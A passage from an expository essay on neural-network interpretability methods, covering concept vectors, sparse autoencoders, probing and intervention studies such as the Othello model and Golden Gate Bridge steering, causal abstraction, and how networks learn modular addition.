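for every photograph. The TCAV score would be a perfect 1, although the network took no account of age. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs would not expose the mistake if the examples of older patients stayed the same. If the examples were balanced between men and women, the vector could come out as (0, 1) and the sensitivity as zero.

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) demonstrated this kind of entanglement with artificial pictures, varying how likely red things were to be triangles. A concept's vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. Nicolson recommends making vectors for several layers and checking how the vectors for related concepts depend on one another.

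### Concepts that do not lie along one direction

Probes and concept vectors can also miss a distinction that is there. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a network that sorts tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose that a layer with two units places the animals at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner from the other three, so the network can easily tell the animals apart. But no straight line has the striped animals on one side and the plain ones on the other. A linear probe for stripes would need a positive total for the striped animals:

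w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives b > 0. It would also need a negative total for the plain ones:

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding these gives b < 0, which is a contradiction. So the probe would fail, even though the striped and plain animals occupy separate parts of the space.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore look for a region instead of a direction. Their classifier classifies an activation by whether it lies closer to the examples with stripes or to those without, so the region can be curved or in several pieces. They then score each category by the share of its pictures whose activations fall inside the region. In tasks involving handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlation between these scores and the share of examples that human annotators marked as having the concept was between 0.86 and 1.00. For TCAV scores, it was between 0.52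 and 0.74.

The comparison is less favourable to regions than it looks. The share of a species' photographs that fall in the "yellow wings" region roughly estimates how many of those birds have yellow wings, so it should agree with the annotators. A TCAV score is instead meant to measure whether the concept affects the output. A curved boundary also makes the probe more powerful, which again raises Hewitt and Liang's worry about how much of the result comes from the probe.

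Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, using the records of 171,942 men. Doctors grade such cancers from 1 to 5. The network did not receive the grade, but it did receive two scores from which doctors calculate it. Linear classifiers trained on the network's activations recovered the grade with 90% to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. Being linear limits what the classifiers could have added, but they might still have worked out the grade from a layer that simply passed on the two scores. Training the same classifiers on the original records would show how much the network had contributed.

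### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods require someone to think of the concept first. If a network sorted retinas by a pattern nobody had noticed, no one would know which examples to collect. Looking at single units doesn't solve this, because one unit may respond to things as different as cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one element of the representation. Under superposition, these directions overlap. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a practical response to superposition.

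A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to break another network's activations down into features and put them back together. Its two parts are an encoder and a decoder. In simplified form, they compute

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where h is the list of activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder produces z, a much longer list in which each number is the strength of one feature. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_d, each multiplied by its strength, to get a reconstruction ĥ. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), the quantity that training tries to make small is

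loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by λ. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that leaving out a feature of strength 2 would increase the squared error by 0.15. This would also reduce the second term by 0.2, so the loss would be lower without the feature. Training therefore favours reconstructions in which nearly all the features are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that the few that remain correspond to separate, recognisable things.

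The training loss does not refer to concepts, so people have to name the features afterwards. Usually a researcher or a language model looks at the inputs for which a feature is strongest and writes a description that fits them. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict the feature's strength on new inputs. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet got its name this way. A name's accuracy depends on which inputs someone examined, because a feature that is strongest for one kind of thing may also be weakly active for others.

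Training an autoencoder to use few features can also distort them. Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 whenever the text mentions an elephant. An autoencoder with a feature for each would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between the two directions could reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, assuming, as is usual, that every feature's direction has the same length. Training may therefore produce an "elephant" feature that includes the animal direction, and an "animal" feature that is active for every animal except elephants. Researchers call this absorption. A feature can also split into several narrower ones. *C²R* (2026) proposes a change to training that reduces both problems.

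### Tests of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 several groups tested whether autoencoder features were as useful as they had seemed. If an autoencoder separates a network's concepts, probes that use its features should need fewer examples than probes that use the raw activations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction on 113 data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They included conditions in which a good set of concepts should help most, such as very few examples, wrong labels and test cases unlike the training cases. Probes on autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

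AxBench, a set of tests that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in the same year, compared ways of detecting concepts in text from a language model's activations. One of the best methods, which was also one of the simplest, subtracts the average activation for other texts from the average for examples of a concept and uses the difference as the concept's direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. However, the concepts came from automatically generated labels for autoencoder features, so some of the failures may have been due to inaccurate labels rather than the features themselves.

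Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet automatic methods rated many of their features about as easy to interpret as those of trained models. A random network still gives similar activations for similar inputs, so a feature may respond to one word and receive a sensible name. A sensible name is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned the concept.

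Features also vary between runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model activations, changing only the random starting weights. In one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features reappeared in other runs. If the features were the model's own concepts, repeated runs should find mostly the same ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests a less damaging interpretation, in which different runs find the same larger regions of the space but divide them up differently. On that view, something in the model is stable, but the individual features are partly a product of the autoencoder.

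In late 2026 researchers were still using sparse autoencoders but disagreed about their value. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that their efficacy "remains debated". In an experiment where the right concepts were known in advance, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence, ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations well but matched the concepts less closely than autoencoders trained with the concepts as a guide. The paper notes that this is expected, since the ordinary ones were trained without that guide, but the result confirms that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* cites work from the same year in which changes to training made separate runs share more of their features.

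### What a set of examples can identify

A better autoencoder or better-chosen examples might remove some of these faults, but Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, thinks another difficulty would remain. He separates a concept's extension from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts (a cat is an animal, for example). Existing methods identify concepts from a limited set of instances, which is compatible with many meanings.

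Räz discusses a network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Researchers compared the parts of each picture that activated a unit with the parts that people had labelled, and concluded that the network had learned the concept of an aeroplane. But the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, since that description fits the same part of the picture. Räz relates this to Quine's argument that pointing at something never fully settles what a word refers to. A method limited to a fixed list of labels may produce "aeroplane" only because "shiny tube" is not on the list.

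Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes the same point about TCAV. If basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange". Adding oranges and basketballs of other colours easily removes that ambiguity, but as with Goodman's "grue", any finite set of examples will leave other ambiguities.

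Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses, because such methods are unlikely to agree by accident. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial pictures whose makers have labelled every part. Both proposals would probably expose many wrong labels, but they could not separate concepts that apply to exactly the same pictures, such as Fodor's example of triangle and trilateral.

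There is nevertheless evidence that networks form units of some kind that are more than accidents of a particular set of examples. Engineers often reuse the layers of a trained network for a different task, and this works well even with little new data. Freiesleben concludes that the network must have learned patterns that are useful beyond its original task. Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang offer more direct evidence in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). They hide parts of an input in different combinations and measure how much the parts contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. For two parts, a and b, the joint contribution is

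I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the network's score with only those parts visible. If the score for "cat" is 5 with the ears and whiskers visible, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, their joint contribution is 3. Li and Zhang found that relatively few combinations accounted for most of a trained network's output. Many of these recurred in other inputs and in separately trained networks, and they tended to favour the same category each time.

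Li and Zhang did not supply examples of any concept, so their result makes it unlikely that everything researchers find in networks comes from the researchers' choice of examples. Räz also thinks that networks learn some relations between concepts, and that these relations belong to a concept's meaning and not just its extension. But a pattern can transfer and distinguish cats well without being a human concept. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found also carried over to new networks and new pictures. For the same reason, the success of reused layers doesn't show that they carry over our concepts.

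Freiesleben is particularly sceptical of the claim that single units represent concepts. Researchers matched units with labelled objects by dividing the area where a unit's activation and the object overlapped by the total area covered by either. They counted a unit as a detector if this share exceeded 4%, and even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. In one network, 37 units counted as detectors of aeroplanes. Other experiments found that networks trained to have less selective units could sort just as well or better. These findings don't count against the claim that concepts are represented across many units, as a direction or a region would be.

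### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. It must be active when instances of the concept are present, and removing or changing it must alter the network's output as one would expect if it played the part of that concept. Probes, regions and sparse autoencoders give evidence only about the first condition. A selective probe that works on new cases shows that a distinction is available in the activations. The network could not use the distinction if it were absent, but its presence doesn't show that the network uses it. In the invented retina classifier in which h₂ rises with age, a probe could read the patient's age from h₂ perfectly even though nothing the network did with the photograph depended on it.

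TCAV comes closer to meeting the second condition, since it calculates how the output would respond to a very small change in the activations. But it gives the wrong result for that network if most of the older patients in the examples are men. To find out whether the network uses age, a researcher would have to change the part of the activations that carries age, leave the rest unchanged and see whether its classification of the patient's sex changed.

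## Changing a network's internal state to test what it uses

In the invented retina classifier, where the score for "male" is 3h₁ and h₂ rises with age, a researcher can change the activations to test whether the network uses the information about age in h₂. Suppose a photograph gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 5, so the score is 6. If she sets h₂ to 0 and lets the rest of the network run, the score is still 6, so the network does not use that information. If she sets h₁ to 0 instead, the score falls to 0.

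An intervention deliberately changes a network's internal state to see what happens to the output. Unlike a probe, it tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. In real networks, a distinction is usually spread over many units, so the hard part is deciding what to change.

### Removing a distinction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, wanted to know whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. To remove a property such as part of speech, they first trained a linear probe to read it from the activations. If the probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the next step is to subtract whatever the activations h contain in that direction:

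h′ = h − (w · h)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The product w · h′ is 0, as it would be for any input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Other directions may carry the same information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts a word.

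Removing any directions might do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave BERT the correct label for the removed property and retrained its final step, to check whether losing that property could explain the damage. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | After removing random directions | After giving the label back |
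|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, and less convincing than the one for part of speech, because the method removed 738 directions, nearly all that the layer has, and removing the same number at random did almost as much damage.

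Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and not need them afterward. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, and removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

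### Swapping in activations from another input

Removing a property can leave the network in a state that no real input would produce. In patching, researchers instead replace some of the network's activations with those it computed for a different input. They usually start with a guess about the steps the network goes through.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items and should answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it should answer "no". One hypothesis is that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test this, researchers can run it on A, A, B, C, where only the left pair matches, and on D, E, F, F, where only the right pair does. The answer to both is "no". They then run the network on A, A, B, C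 again, but replace the activations thought to carry the left pair's result with those from D, E, F, F. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "yes", as if neither pair matched. It can't have copied this answer from either input, since both gave "no". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers also use patching to find where a network stores information. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it stopped answering "Paris", then put back the original activations a few at a time to see which ones restored the answer.

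### The Othello model

The best-known intervention on a model's internal representation of a changing situation involves the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

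Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict the next move from such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it reliably produced legal moves even in games whose opening the researchers had left out of its training, which ruled out simple memorisation. Linear probes had a high error rate when used to read the position from the model's activations, but non-linear probes reduced it to 1.7%.

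A non-linear probe might have computed the board position itself, so Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe classified a black disc as white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not in the game it had been given. Li compares the model to a crow that has listened to many games through a window and begins to call out legal moves. Somebody finds seeds on its perch arranged like the discs on the board, and moves them. If the crow's next call fits the new position, it is hard to maintain that the crow only repeats sounds it has heard.

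Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that linear probes worked after all when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. If the model represents ownership and turn as separate directions, the black discs lie at opposite corners of a square, like the striped animals in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, and no straight line can separate them from the white ones. The earlier researchers had probed for the categories they used to describe the board instead of the ones the model used. Nanda and colleagues also erased a disc from the model's representation, and the model's moves again changed to fit.

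Later findings were mixed. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are empty. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that the model used many narrow rules. One updated particular squares only after a move to A4 with certain neighbouring squares occupied, and others tracked how late it was in the game and made moves to the edge more likely. But in 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found very similar internal boards in larger and more recent models.

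The model's internal states meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representation, since they correlate with the contents of the squares and editing them changes the moves in the right way. This is much better evidence than a high share of legal moves would be. But the main model was trained on random games, in which nobody was trying to win. If understanding a move includes knowing its purpose, the experiment gives no evidence that the model understands moves. Another version, trained on championship games, was also sensitive to squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal, as one might expect if it had learned something about good play.

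### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A researcher can also make a feature stronger than the input does, which is called steering. If v is the feature's direction, z its present strength and s the strength she wants, she replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + (s − z)v

and lets the model continue. If a feature never exceeds 4 in ordinary use and the prompt leaves it at 0, fixing it at ten times its maximum means adding 40v.

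In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They first tested its sensitivity, meaning whether it was active whenever the bridge came up. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages, and to pictures. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would have responded to these too, so they also tested its specificity. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, although it could be weakly active for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

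Anthropic's researchers then fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model had said that it was an AI and had none. The steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour, its towers and its cables. It brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version under the name Golden Gate Claude.

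Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a working counterpart of a concept, because it unites many ways of presenting the bridge and affects what the model says. The evidence that it unites them is good. The steering result is harder to interpret, because the feature was set to ten times its maximum, a level the model never reaches on its own, and it may have effects there that it doesn't have at normal levels. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off when somebody asks about the bridge and see whether the model can still answer.

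Steering has also turned out to be less useful than the demonstration suggested. AxBench, the 2025 comparison in which sparse autoencoders did poorly at detecting concepts, found that asking for a subject in the prompt worked better than any steering method it tested. This result concerns how well steering controls a model's output, and doesn't show that the bridge feature plays no part when the model discusses bridges.

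### Between obeying a rule and storing it

Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they fit equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Budding uses this example to explain an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies put forward in 1990. Conforming to both rules doesn't show how the network works. A traditional program, by contrast, may have a rule written in its code or database and look it up each time. Davies's tacit knowledge lies between merely conforming to a rule and looking it up. Nobody can read the rule off the system, but something inside the system corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour.

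The network's answer to a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which rule fits its answers better, but not whether one mechanism produces them all or the network has memorised each picture separately. Davies therefore sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" do.
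- **Causal systematicity:** where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. There should be a common cause of the answer "Paris" in every sentence about the Eiffel Tower.
- **Syntactic structure:** the internal representations of those inputs must share some property that brings the common mechanism into play. ("Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.)

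An intervention can test for the common mechanism. If the network has one for the Eiffel Tower, changing it should alter the answer to every question about where the tower is, but not the answers about where the Brandenburg Gate is. If the network has memorised its sentences one by one, a change would affect only one of them. This also answers an objection by Quine to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's behaviour was guiding it. On Davies's account, that depends on what causes the behaviour.

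Davies thought that networks which spread their representations over many units would fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may share no property that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that Davies's account doesn't require an identical property. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in the space of activations, and she argues that this closeness is enough if it leads the model to process the words in the same way.

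Budding's evidence that it does comes from the second half of Meng and colleagues' study. After locating the activations that restored "Paris", they changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new answer when the question was asked in other ways, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. In another of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin generates the statement that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

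Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over and sometimes disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing those identified by Meng and colleagues' search, so the search may not find where a fact is stored. The edit was also designed to produce a new answer, so it may have created a common cause for the answers instead of revealing an existing one.

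Some philosophers also object to calling such states knowledge. A person needs the concepts of France and of a capital to know what the capital of France is, but a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. People can also use their beliefs in almost any kind of reasoning, but they use a tacit rule of grammar only when speaking or listening. Budding acknowledges the objection and sets it aside because she is interested in what explains a model's behaviour.

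The objection can't be set aside when the question is whether a network grasps a concept. A network with a single mechanism that led from pointy ears to "cat" could satisfy Davies's conditions for that rule without having the concept of an ear or a cat. His account usefully separates systems that merely behave as if they followed a rule from systems in which something corresponds to the rule, but it doesn't require the second kind to have concepts.

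### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from a different idea, that understanding means grasping connections. They sort the evidence from inside language models into three tiers by what the model connects.

In the lowest tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding, a model uses a feature to connect the many appearances of one thing. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for transport infrastructure, is active for trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. A feature for eyes that Tarng and colleagues found in 2025 responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw an eye. Beckmann and Queloz add that features can activate related features, as when "cat" activates "mammal". This begins to address Brandom's complaint about the parrot, but one feature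 only causes the other to activate, as the conveyor belt tips a box into a skip, and does not yet serve as a reason for it.

The middle tier concerns the state of the world. Some of it is fixed in training, when the weights come to link the bridge with San Francisco. The Othello model's board belongs here too, and is more impressive because the model updates it as the game goes on. In the highest tier, a model replaces many separate facts with a principle that covers them all. The main evidence is a small network that at first memorised sums in a kind of clock arithmetic and later developed a general method for them. (The method itself belongs with the procedures that researchers have recovered in full.)

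Beckmann and Queloz find that these mechanisms work alongside memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb in language models, in a "motley mix" whose parts sometimes help and sometimes outweigh one another. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that handled an argument's form correctly, but the model was still less willing to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetations, than one about apples and fruit.

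Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly separated a language model's memorization from its other abilities by removing the weights that each matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

People also use rules of thumb, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can notice and override these rules, and because they try to explain many things with a few principles. Even broad success cannot show which kind of mechanism produced it, so they conclude that a model's success doesn't justify as much trust as the same success would in a person. When a sound method and a shortcut both contribute to a model's output, the question of whether the model understood may have no clear answer.

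### When the mapping does the work

A finding such as the Othello board depends on translating the network's activations into something people can describe. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this translation. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that intervening on either has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. In practice, researchers often train a mapping, φ, that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They replace part of that list with the corresponding part from another input, use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

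Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping φ can be arbitrarily complicated, the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough mapping can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and select activations that produce this answer. One could match the retina classifier in this way to any procedure that gives the same verdicts, even a made-up one.

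The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. In the task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names recur. With a powerful non-linear mapping, they matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes therefore applies to interventions too. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, and the match broke down when the names in the test were different from those used to train the mapping.

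Stricter mappings don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to say whether exactly one of two inputs was on. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or check for each input whether it is on without the other. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts that did the whole task alone, and on average about 536 consistent ways of labelling the units in each part as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps had exactly the right effects. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

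That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Larger networks had more, though training on several tasks at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could differ. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

Whether this matters depends on what one wants to know. Several explanations may be equally good for predicting and controlling a network. A well-designed removal can show whether the retina classifier uses age without a unique account of everything the classifier does. But having several explanations is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to identify a network's concepts. Looking inside seemed to offer a way to tell whether Fodor's perfect sorter of triangles measured angles or counted sides, but it would not settle the question if both descriptions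 passed every swap.

Researchers have proposed several restrictions to prevent such results. The strictest matches each step of the algorithm to its own group of units, so that the mapping itself can do little of the computation. It fails where distinctions are spread over units that also serve other purposes. Sutter and colleagues suggest that a mapping should also have to work on inputs unlike those used to train it, such as new names, since one that only fits its training cases reveals little about the network. Researchers could also weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, as some do with probes, but nobody has found a principled way to set the trade-off. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the smallest explanation and found that this did not narrow the choice to one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify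 whatever it leaves out, or in requiring it to satisfy several independent criteria.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, partly because features often seem to lie along directions and partly because a linear mapping can add less computation of its own. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, linear mappings matched the algorithm well only after the model had been trained, and the match improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the linear mapping reflects what the model is really doing, but say they cannot justify this formally.

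*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that neuroscientists, who use similar mappings between brains and models, disagree about whether the linear restriction is too loose or too strict. Small networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations. As of August 2025, however, there was no known case of a trained large language model using a non-linear representation of this kind. This supports the restriction only weakly, because researchers have mostly searched these models with linear methods.

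## Procedures recovered from networks, and whether a model can state its own

Researchers have traced the computation in a few small networks from input to output and written it as a procedure a person could follow with a calculator. The clearest case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1, the answer is a + b, minus p if the total is p or more.

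In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network is a classifier with 113 categories, one for each possible sum. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The numbers enter as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

### Adding by going round a circle

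The trained network gives each number a position on a circle. The number a goes to the point with coordinates

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p)

where k is a whole number that sets the size of each step. When k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. The network then combines the positions of the two numbers by a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

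with x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p. A similar rule gives the sine. The result is the position of a + b, and since a full turn leads back to the same place, 9 has the same position as 2 on a clock with seven hours. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and picks the c with the highest score.

For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. With k = 1, c = 2 scores cos(2π), which is 1, and c = 3 scores cos(12π/7), which is about 0.62. One value of k is therefore enough to find the answer, but the margin shrinks as p grows. With p = 113, an answer that was one too high would score 0.998. Adding the scores for several values of k widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well for one value scores badly for others.

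| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it gave them equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

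Nobody built this method into the network, so the researchers had to show that it was there. The same few waves appeared in the positions of the numbers, in the activations and in the output. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single value of k. The last step of the network used almost nothing except ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each k.

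The researchers also tested the procedure by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the error much larger, but removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the error, while removing those ten and keeping the rest made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. This is stronger evidence than most interventions provide, because the recovered procedure predicts which removals will harm performance and which won't. The procedure doesn't explain everything, since about 15% of the units fit the formula less well.

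### From memorising to a method

The same network began by memorising its training pairs. For a long time, a network of this kind is right about those pairs and wrong about nearly all others. Then its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rises to almost 100%. Researchers call this grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

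Nanda and colleagues used the procedure they had recovered to see what happened in between. At each stage of training, they removed the five waves from the output and tested the network on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it still did well, so it had evidently memorised those answers without using the waves. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the waves hurt its performance more and more, although its scores with the waves left in hardly changed on either training pairs or new ones. The memorised answers then faded, and the score on new pairs jumped only at that stage.

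The training also penalised large weights. The method with waves needs smaller weights than a memorised list does, and the networks never switched from the list to the waves without this penalty or something like it.

For thousands of training passes, the network contained most of a general method for addition but failed nearly every new sum. The held-out test understated what the network had learned, whereas the usual concern is that such tests overstate it. It is also hard to say what the network's procedure was during that time, because it had two and both contributed to its answers.

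### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on modular addition with p = 59 and concluded that not all of the networks used this method, which the paper calls the clock. Some used another, the pizza. A pizza network also puts the numbers on circles, but then finds the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint lies in. This takes only averages and absolute values, whereas the clock has to multiply.

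The weakness of the pizza is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre itself, which belongs to no slice. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, but their sums are different. The effect also appears in the scores, which are approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as a and b get closer to being opposite. With seven hours and k = 1, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both come to 2, and a clock network gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. A pizza network gives it about 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3.

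The pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in one network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues left that network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Each circle fails on pairs of numbers that are opposite on it. Pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another, so the complete network got every sum right, and its accuracy did not reveal the failures of the individual circles.

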